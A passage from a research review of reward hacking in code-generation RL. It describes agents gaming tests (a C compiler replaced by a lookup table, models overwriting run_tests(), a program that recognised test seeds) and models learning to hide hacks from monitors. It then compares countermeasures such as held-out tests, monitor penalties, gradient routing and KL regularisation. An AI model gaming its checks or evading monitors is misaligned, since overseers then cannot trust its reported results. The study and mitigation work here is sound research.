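For a task like vehicle routing, using new instances would require little extra computation. At each step, the software would have to run the expert operator on 30 new problems for comparison, in addition to the 7,680 runs it may already need. For ordinary programming tests, the developers also need the correct output for every new input, which usually requires a trusted solution.

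However, fresh instances from one generator share that generator's peculiarities. *EoH-S* (2025) notes that heuristics that excel on training instances often fail on instances with different distributions or sizes.

### Limiting what the scores give away

Once a held-out result influences a later choice, the held-out set is no longer independent of that choice. *The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated this with 10,000 simulated random variables and a label equally likely to be either of two values, which no method could predict correctly more than 50% of the time. A simulated analyst picked the 500 variables that best matched the label in a training set, kept those that the held-out set confirmed, and combined them into a classifier. Its accuracy on the held-out set was over 63%, because that set had already helped choose the variables.

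Their remedy, Thresholdout, restricts what the analyst learns:

1. It compares a result on the training set with the same result on the held-out set.
2. If they differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training result.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out result with some random noise added.

The answers stay accurate until the number of questions is exponential in the size of the held-out set, or the number of failed comparisons is quadratic in it. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) presents the quadratic limit as a weakness. With 30 instances, the square is only 900, and RFTHGS generated that many programs in under four steps. The exact limit also depends on constants, but a set this small clearly leaves little room for failed comparisons.

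Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied public leaderboards of machine-learning competitions, where teams submit predictions repeatedly and see a score each time. Their method announces a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. The announced score can therefore change only a limited number of times, so teams learn little from it about the hidden answers.

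With k submissions and n hidden answers, the Ladder's error is at most proportional to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). Blum and Hardt also proved that no method can guarantee an error of smaller order than √(log k / n), even if all the submissions are fixed in advance. This lower bound has the same form as the luckiest program's advantage, calculated above.

An ordinary leaderboard can have a much larger error. In an attack that Blum and Hardt describe, a competitor submits random answers k times, keeps the submissions that score better than chance, and takes a majority vote among them. The leaderboard's error then grows in proportion to √(k/n). For 400 submissions and 4,000 hidden answers, ignoring constants, √(k/n) is 0.32, while √(log k / n) is 0.04.

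GRPO partly resembles this attack, since it also reinforces whatever scores above average. But a routing heuristic can store far fewer details that score well by chance than a list of 4,000 answers can, so the same growth is unlikely.

Real competitions can show much less overfitting than the attack. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest and found that the leaderboard's errors were generally no larger than chance would produce. They suggest that competitors who only check whether a new submission clearly beats their best one are in effect following the Ladder. The contest result is less reassuring for reinforcement learning, because GRPO uses every score, including tiny differences between poor programs.

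A reward could also ignore improvements below a margin, but the gains in vehicle routing are so small that many groups would then contain no differences to learn from.

### The test split in the vehicle-routing study

RFTHGS's 30 training instances come from the X set of CVRPLIB, a public library of routing problems. Zhu and colleagues write that the model never sees these instances, "ensuring fairness and generalization". Hiding them stops the model from writing routes for particular customers into its code, but training can still favour operators that happen to suit those 30 problems.

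The fixed random seed mentioned in the prompt may add to the effect, because an operator that benefits from a lucky sequence of random choices would get the same sequence each time. Some of the rise in reward during training, including the average passing the expert operator's level, could therefore be adaptation to the training set. Testing on a second set of instances, never used to compute the reward, would have shown how much of the rise was adaptation.

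The size of this bias depends on s, which Zhu and colleagues do not report. If an operator's improvement over the expert varied by 0.2 percentage points from one instance to the next, the limit of 0.85s would be 0.17 points, nearly as large as RFTHGS's largest gain in the final test, 0.18 points.

That test also used the X set. Zhu and colleagues do not say that they removed the 30 training instances, so the two smallest size classes may include instances used to compute the reward during training. RFTHGS's gains on the three larger classes, whose sizes were absent from training, are the best evidence that it learned more than the quirks of those 30 instances. The two smallest classes show no clear sign of overfitting, since one had the largest gain and the other had the only loss.

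Reporting only the best of 16 operators adds a separate bias in every size class. If Zhu and colleagues chose that operator by its test results, the test set was no longer fully held out. In a size class with 20 instances, the best of 16 equally good operators would look better than it is by at most 0.53s, or about 0.1 points if s is again 0.2, which is comparable to the gains on the larger problems.

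The untrained OpenAI models also had 16 attempts each, but fewer of their operators compiled, so their best results were chosen from fewer candidates. The expert operator had a single attempt. Zhu and colleagues could easily have removed this bias by choosing the operator on separate instances and running only that one on the test set.

*Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* (Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues, 2025) separates the two sets more clearly. Its system, Robusta, prompts a model to improve heuristics for directing network traffic, without training the model. The researchers withheld 1,500 samples from the model and plotted training and held-out results side by side throughout the search, so readers can see whether the two diverge.

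On the held-out samples, the new heuristics' worst shortfall from the optimum was 0.5% of the original heuristic's, compared with 14% for an earlier system, FunSearch. The original heuristic did badly on all these samples, so the results show that the new heuristics fixed known weaknesses but may not reveal new ones. On a larger network, a heuristic developed on a smaller one reduced the worst shortfall only from 46% to 27%. Karimi and colleagues did not count reward hacks, so their results are evidence only about generalisation.

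### What a gap between two scores means

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, used held-out tests to measure reward hacking on 30 large programming tasks, from a parser for a simple data format to an operating-system kernel. Coding agents could run visible tests of individual features as often as their budget allowed. The held-out tests combined the same features. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables and group rows separately, while a held-out test did both in one query. The measure is

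reward hacking gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate.

The models did not train on these tasks, but the visible scores guided their revisions. Nearly all the agents achieved near-perfect visible scores. The gap was larger for weaker models and longer programs. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

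In the most extreme example, an agent had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search discarded it because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

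Choosing by the held-out score would have kept the genuine compiler, so held-out tests can reduce hacking if developers act on the results. Each such choice makes the tests slightly less independent, but the effect is small if there are few choices. Picking the best of 10 equally good programs on 1,000 random tests inflates the winner's score by at most about 3.4 percentage points on average, since the standard deviation of a pass-or-fail result cannot exceed 0.5.

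Ordinary bugs can also widen the gap between visible and held-out test scores, so the gap does not directly measure how often models hack. In SpecBench, deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the code failed when features had to work together. One database built this way passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. This failure may reflect the limits of the agent's ability more than exploitation of the tests.

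Zhao and colleagues found the gap even in a compiler that Claude had written under careful human supervision. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests but 83.3% of the held-out ones. Most of its failures came from accepting invalid programs, which its development test suite never included. About half of the 299 held-out tests came from that same suite, so that half was not really held out for this compiler.

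Zhao and colleagues also added tests of combined features to the visible set. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points on one database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler task, and barely changed on several others. More tests helped when the agent could do the work but the original visible tests didn't require it, and sometimes widened the gap when the task was too hard.

The SpecBench paper also reprints an earlier study by the same group, which used different measures and different tasks from SpecBench's 30. In that study, the hacking rate was the share of optimisations that improved a public score without improving a private one. The rate was 73.8% on 43 GPU-kernel tasks from Kernel-Bench and 46.8% on 10 algorithm-design tasks from ALE-Bench.

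The kernel figure probably overstates deliberate hacking. The public score measured a kernel's speed in isolation, while the private score measured the training speed of a whole model. A genuinely faster kernel might not measurably improve the private score if it accounts for little of the model's training time.

The earlier study also reports a hacking gap, the difference between the public and private improvements, each divided by baseline performance. GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest hacking rate of three models on the kernel tasks, at 70.5%, but the largest gap, at 0.96. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate, at 84.0%, but the smallest gap, at 0.70. Hacking rate and hacking gap can therefore rank models differently.

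*EvilGenie* directly checks what the failures mean. Gabor and colleagues held out 30% of each problem's tests, up to 10, without telling the agents. In 462 attempts by three coding agents, 14 programs passed all the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven of these were hacks, three were heuristic solutions, three were honest but too slow, and one missed an unusual case.

The held-out tests also missed some misbehaviour. Three heuristic solutions by Claude Code passed every test, and some hacks failed even the visible tests, so comparing visible and held-out scores could not identify either kind. A GPT-5 judge that read the programs wrongly flagged one program on the sound problems and missed no known hack, although people did not check every program it did not flag. Adding held-out tests to the judge brought "only minimal improvement".

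This result may be due more to the tests than to the method. Gabor and colleagues chose their held-out tests at random from the original suite, so both sets probably had the same blind spots. SpecBench's held-out tests were deliberately different from the visible ones. Random held-out tests can still be useful as a first filter, because they take less compute than a judge and persuasive text in the program does not affect their results.

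### When the extra tests are wrong

Adding tests to the reward after finding a gap can make the problem worse if the tests are faulty. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, tried to repair bug-fixing tasks whose tests accepted wrong solutions. A language model wrote new tests to block those solutions. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on the known correct solution, 65 (61.9%) rejected it. Some had simple mistakes, such as a wrong import path.

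If a program had to pass three such tests, and their faults were independent, a correct solution would pass all three only about 5% of the time. Training would then penalise correct solutions and leave special-casing as one of the few ways to earn the reward.

The remedy is to run every new test on the correct solution and discard any test that solution fails. Each test must also reject the wrong solution it was written to catch. In one round of repairs, a model judge rated seven of eight tasks as fixed by the new tests, but running the tests confirmed only one fix.

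The 61.9% figure comes from 11 tasks and one model, Claude Sonnet 4, so it may not apply to newer models. In later work with newer models, Rajan produced tests that accepted the correct solution and rejected the wrong one for 290 of 324 wrong fixes. That result counts only tests that passed these checks, so it is not a new failure rate.

Those wrong fixes came from attempts at bug-fixing tasks that developers had selected to train a coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B. Every selected attempt had passed its task's tests. Rajan compared 873 of them with the correct fixes by running both, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% to be wrong. Estimates from other model reviews ranged from 6.4% to 10.5%. One of the programs recognised the random seeds used by the tests and returned answers from a table.

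It is less clear how much the trained model would improve with better tests. Rajan cites a preregistered experiment on whether leaky tests harm GRPO training, which found a difference of only 0.20 points in held-out results on MBPP, a set of short entry-level tasks. Leaky tests may matter more on long tasks, where SpecBench found much larger gaps, but SpecBench did not involve training any models.

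## How do other countermeasures compare?

Researchers have measured how several other countermeasures affect hacking. In experiments on small models, the best of them cut hack rates from above 40% to 5% or less, and the models still got better at solving problems honestly. Most of these methods rely on a monitor, which is any detector that flags suspected hacks. Some fixes described earlier lack such figures. The Kevin team reported no hack rates for its format checks, the Frontis-MA1 team reported none for its judge, and held-out tests can only reveal hacking.

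### One model and one loophole

Wong, Engels and Nanda ran a controlled comparison in *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026). Qwen3-4B had to solve medium and hard LeetCode problems. As in the SimHack experiments, the model could replace `run_tests()`, the function that checked its program, with its own version.

An output counted as a hack if it passed its own tests but failed the real ones. In the team's first experiments, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09% of its outputs before training. With no countermeasure, hacking became the dominant behavior within about 80 to 100 training steps in every run they observed. The trained models then hacked in 79% of outputs on new problems. In another 14%, they solved the problem but replaced the tests anyway.

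Some of the replacement tests returned immediately, some printed results without checking them, and others checked only a few easy cases. Each also came with an attempt at a different problem, so a duplicate penalty that compares whole programs would probably have missed most of these hacks.

### Penalties and screening

Wong and colleagues tried both penalizing flagged outputs and screening them out. The penalty subtracted 3 points from a flagged output's reward, which cancelled the 3 points for passing the tests. Screening excluded the output from the update, so the output had no direct effect on training.

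With a monitor that was always right, the penalty kept the hack rate near 0% and screening kept it at 0.9%. Both models solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. Screening was slightly less effective because it removes hacks from training without penalizing them. Outputs that solved the problem and also replaced the tests didn't count as hacks under the definition, so they stayed in training and the model replaced tests more and more often.

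Real monitors make mistakes, and these mistakes affected screening more than the penalty. Across all imperfect monitors, the hack rate rose above 20% in four screening runs but only one penalty run. Less accurate monitors also harmed honest performance more, because they flagged more honest programs. At equal accuracy, screening preserved about 2.3 percentage points more performance than the penalty.

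The penalty run that failed used a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time. Any well-formed answer earned 0.5, so a hack earned 3.5 if the monitor missed it and 0.5 if the monitor caught it. On average, a hack earned

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8,

which is more than the 0.5 for an unflagged honest failure. A penalty of 4 would have lowered the average to −0.1, but it would also have cost wrongly flagged honest programs more.

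Whether a model earns more reward by hacking also depends on how often its honest attempts succeed. If the same monitor wrongly flags 10% of honest outputs, a correct program earns 3.2 on average and an incorrect one earns 0.2. More than 20% of honest attempts must then succeed for honest attempts to earn more than hacks on average.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) repeated the coding experiments with ten runs per setting instead of three and twice as many training steps. It found that easier problems reduced hacking with or without a monitor, as this arithmetic would suggest.

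Penalties were less effective in the larger study, where most runs still hacked when the penalty came from an ordinary language-model judge or from a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. In the first experiments, a probe penalty had prevented hacking in all three runs. That probe was trained on hacks from the same environment, whereas the later one was trained on other data. When Wong and colleagues trained a new probe on hacks from three unprotected runs, it again suppressed hacking well.

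A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it prevented reward hacking. Simulated monitors with random errors did at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. Penalising the hacks a monitor detects can teach a model to hide them instead of stopping, and random errors have no pattern for the model to exploit.

### Lowering the reward for shortcut-like outputs

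Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, developed a penalty that needs no examples of hacked code. They used nearly the same loophole and rewards as Wong and colleagues. They mainly studied Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, two small models released before reinforcement learning on automatic scores became standard.

Without a countermeasure, both models attempted to hack, mostly stopped, then resumed later in training. In about the first ten steps, many outputs replaced the tests, but the new tests contained real checks that the model's own program failed. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly attempted honest solutions, which seldom worked on these problems. After that, they began writing tests that only printed messages, and hacking became the dominant behavior. This pattern appeared in all five runs of each model, so an early fall in hacking may be temporary.

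Wu and Tang tested whether the shortage of honest rewards caused hacking to return. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving tasks honestly and never went back to hacking, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, went back to it. They also limited how many correct outputs could count in each update, and hacking returned sooner when the limit was lower.

Their countermeasure, Advantage Modification, works as follows:

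1. Write 80 pairs of sentences on subjects other than code. In each pair, one sentence favours an illegitimate shortcut, such as closing support tickets without fixing anything, and the other favours doing the job properly.
2. Run 60 pairs through the model and average the difference in its internal activations. The result is a "shortcut direction". The other 20 pairs serve as a check.
3. During training, score each output by how strongly its activations point in that direction.
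4. Lower the reward of outputs that score above their group's average, then compute advantages as usual.

In the more effective of two versions, the software multiplies the reward of such an output by

1 − α ÷ (1 + e^(−z)),

where z is the number of standard deviations by which its score exceeds the average, and α sets the strength. Consider a successful hack with a reward of 3.5 and z = 1. With α = 1 it keeps 0.94, which is still more than the 0.5 for an honest program that compiles but fails. With α = 2 its reward becomes −1.62. This probably explains why raising α from 1 to 2 cut Phi-4-mini's hack rate from 84.0% to 24.9%.

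The table shows the results with α = 2. Pass@1 is the share of LeetCode problems solved with one program when the loophole is closed.

| Training | Phi-4-mini hack rate | Phi-4-mini pass@1 | Llama hack rate | Llama pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No countermeasure | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Removing the shortcut direction as the model writes | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
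| Advantage Modification | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| No loophole during training | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

Advantage Modification also lowered Qwen3-4B's hack rate from 79.0% to 18.1% and raised its pass@1 from 11.5% to 20.1%. These are large effects, but the models still hacked often. The method's lead over an ordinary judge is only 7 to 9 percentage points, and Wu and Tang give no margins of error.

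With α = 2, the formula takes away the whole reward or more from any output with an above-average score, even if no output in the group is a hack. Roughly half the outputs in a typical group are above average. Yet when Phi-4-mini trained without the loophole, the method lowered its pass@1 only from 15.2% to 15.0%. This may be because correct and incorrect programs lose their rewards about equally often, so correct ones still get a higher reward on average.

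### How well monitors recognise hacks

General-purpose language models can be poor at spotting subtle hacks. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* introduces TRACE, a benchmark of 517 coding sessions written by an AI agent and checked by software engineers. The agent hacks in 268 of them. GPT-5.2, the best model tested in January 2026, scored 45% when it judged each session alone and 63% when it compared sessions in groups.

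These scores are macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and averages the result over hacked and honest sessions, so they do not measure the share of hacks a model caught. On this benchmark's mix of sessions, a monitor that never raised a false alarm would score 45% by catching one hack in eight. Claude Opus 4.5 came close to this when it judged sessions alone. All its flags were correct, but it missed most of the hacks.

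Judging programs in groups would suit GRPO, which already samples several programs per prompt. However, the judge models identified hacks best when most programs in the group were legitimate, so the advantage would shrink as hacking spread.

A monitor built for one model and a few known shortcuts can do much better. *hacktrace* covers 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at contest problems and labels the shortcuts, including those that failed. Its best monitor combines the model's internal activations with features of the finished code. Given one attempt with a shortcut and one without on the same new problem, the monitor ranked them correctly 99.7% of the time on average. It caught 99% of shortcuts while wrongly flagging 1% of the other attempts.

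Even that error rate matters when hacks are rare. If one output in 1,000 is a hack, the monitor would raise about ten false alarms for each hack it caught. Penalizing flagged outputs would still leave 99% of honest outputs unaffected, but anyone reviewing the flagged outputs by hand would find mostly honest programs.

The *hacktrace* team also used versions of the monitor as a penalty:

reward = 1 if the visible tests pass, otherwise 0, minus λ × monitor score.

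The monitor score ranges from 0 to 1. The table shows results from one set of runs, with 16 runs at each penalty strength.

| Penalty strength (λ) | Share of passing programs that cheat | Honest passes per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 81.6% | 8.2 |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5 |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1 |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4 |

When the monitor penalty has weight λ, a hack that passes and gets the highest monitor score earns 1 − λ, while an honest failure with a score of 0 earns 0. With λ = 0.5, the hack still earns more. With λ = 1 they tie, and the hack earns more if its monitor score is at all below the maximum. In every setting with λ = 2 or 10, the penalty cut the cheating share from 82–91% to 1–5%.

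The starting rates are high partly because the prompt told the model to pass the tests by any means necessary. "Honest" means only that a program passed and a judge saw no shortcut in it. With a strong penalty, 16% to 17% of attempts were honest and also passed hidden tests, compared with 3% to 6% without one.

### Storing hacks where they can be deleted

Gradient routing uses a monitor to control which of the model's parameters an output can update, and leaves the reward unchanged. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) added two sets of new parameters to an existing model, one to keep and one to delete after training. Flagged outputs update only the set to be deleted, while all other outputs update both. To keep the model working after the deletion, they also trained the set to be kept by itself on LeetCode problems that had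 no loophole.

They tested this on Qwen3-8B with Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic task. Their monitor detected only one hack, replacing the test with one that always passes. Without a countermeasure, the model learned to do this in most outputs. A penalty eliminated that hack, but about 26% of outputs then used a different one that the monitor never flagged, so anyone relying on the monitor would have concluded that the model was honest.

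With gradient routing, the final model hacked in 1.6% of outputs, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning. The share of problems it solved honestly rose from 60.2% to 79.2%. When the researchers let every output update both sets of parameters and then deleted one, the model still hacked in about 22% of outputs, so the routing itself greatly reduced hacking.

One reason may be that the flagged hack keeps its full reward during training. Once the model uses it regularly, other hacks earn no extra reward and have little chance to spread. Deleting the parameters then removes the flagged hack.

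This also creates a risk. If the model hacks in every output, training has no honest solutions to reinforce, and a penalty would work better. Some useful skills may also end up in the deleted parameters. Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks and monitors for which a penalty fails, so their results don't show how often gradient routing would be the better choice in practice.

### Limiting how much the model changes

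A KL penalty discourages drift from the starting model. It needs no monitor, but it can also prevent useful learning. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem by measuring drift somewhere else.

They propose that a model has a default persona, which it shows when it has no system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's request). This persona also influences its behaviour under other prompts. They trained Qwen3-4B with a system prompt that told it to act as a programmer, and applied the KL penalty only to its answers without a system prompt. The model could therefore change how it behaved as a programmer but had to keep its default behaviour. They call this method persona-preserving regularisation.

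The experiment used Wong and colleagues' test-overwriting loophole. The table averages the results over four system prompts, one of which explicitly forbade hacking.

| Training | Hack rate | Problems solved correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 39.5% |
| GRPO alone | 50.0% | 44.0% |
| GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty | 0% | 40.3% |
| GRPO with inoculation prompting | 37.6% | 39.1% |
| GRPO with persona-preserving regularisation | 0.05% | 44.2% |

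The ordinary KL penalty stopped hacking mostly by preventing learning, since it kept less than a fifth of GRPO's gain in accuracy. The persona-based penalty kept all of that gain, but the gain was under 5 points, and repeated runs often varied by several points. Both penalties had the same weight, so a weaker ordinary penalty might have allowed more learning. It would still have to be strong enough to prevent hacking, because Wong and colleagues' models learned to hack despite a KL penalty.

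Hacking almost disappeared even under the programmer prompt, where the persona-based penalty did not apply. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty makes the hack rarer under every prompt, so reinforcement learning seldom strengthens it.

That explanation implies that the method has limits. When the researchers taught models to hack from worked examples instead, the same kind of penalty reduced hacking under other prompts but not under the training prompt, where the rate stayed at 74% or higher. The method may therefore do little for a model that has already learned to hack from its fine-tuning data, as in Khalifa and colleagues' experiments. It may also be weaker against a shortcut the starting model often takes, such as copying code from the prompt, because continuing to take it involves little drift.

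### Permitting hacking during training

In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that hacking is acceptable, then remove that instruction before the model is used. They hope the model will learn to hack only when it has permission.

Inoculation prompting does not reliably reduce hacking itself. In the table above, it lowered the average hack rate only from 50.0% to 37.6% and eliminated the gain in accuracy. In Wong and colleagues' first experiments, some runs ended with little hacking and others with a lot, and the prompt that best prevented hacking also harmed performance the most. Ward and colleagues had better results when only half of their training prompts allowed a hack. Inoculation prompting then did as well as gradient routing, perhaps because the model was still rewarded for honest work on the other half.

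There is stronger evidence that the method protects against the wider misbehaviour that can follow hacking. *Shallow Beliefs* found that models trained with a permissive prompt still learned to hack, but behaved about as well on other tests as models that had never learned to. Models trained on the invented documents described earlier learned to hack sooner and then misbehaved more than hacking models without that training. Their misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the hacking models without it.

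Even the benefit of permissive prompts is uncertain. *Shallow Beliefs* notes that a separate replication by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit.

### The methods side by side

The results below come from different models, tasks and definitions of a hack, so small differences between rows mean little. Every measured effect comes from a model with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

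| Method | What it needs to know about the hack | Measured effect on hacking | Cost to honest performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty with a perfect monitor | Exactly which outputs are hacks | 79% to about 0% | None found |
| Screening with a perfect monitor | Exactly which outputs are hacks | 79% to 0.9% | None found |
| Penalty with an ordinary judge or probe | What hacks generally look like | Unreliable: most runs still hacked in the larger study | Often large, because honest programs lose reward too |
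| Strong *hacktrace* penalty | Many labelled attempts at similar hacks | Cheating among passing programs fell from 82–91% to 1–5% | None apparent: honest passes rose |
| Advantage Modification | Only what shortcuts have in common in general | 79–99.9% to 15–25% | Some: Phi-4-mini solved 12.0%, against 15.2% without the loophole |
| Gradient routing | How to recognise at least one common kind | Most outputs to 1.6% | Small in the main test, but severe if no honest outputs remain |
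| Ordinary KL penalty | Nothing | 50% to 0% | Most of the gain from training |
| Persona-preserving regularisation | Nothing | 50% to 0.2% or less | None found |
| Inoculation prompting | Enough to write a prompt that permits it | 50% to 38%, with large variation | All of the gain from training in one study |
| Duplicate penalty | A stored program that the hack will resemble | Unmeasured for code | Unmeasured: repeated honest solutions may lose reward |
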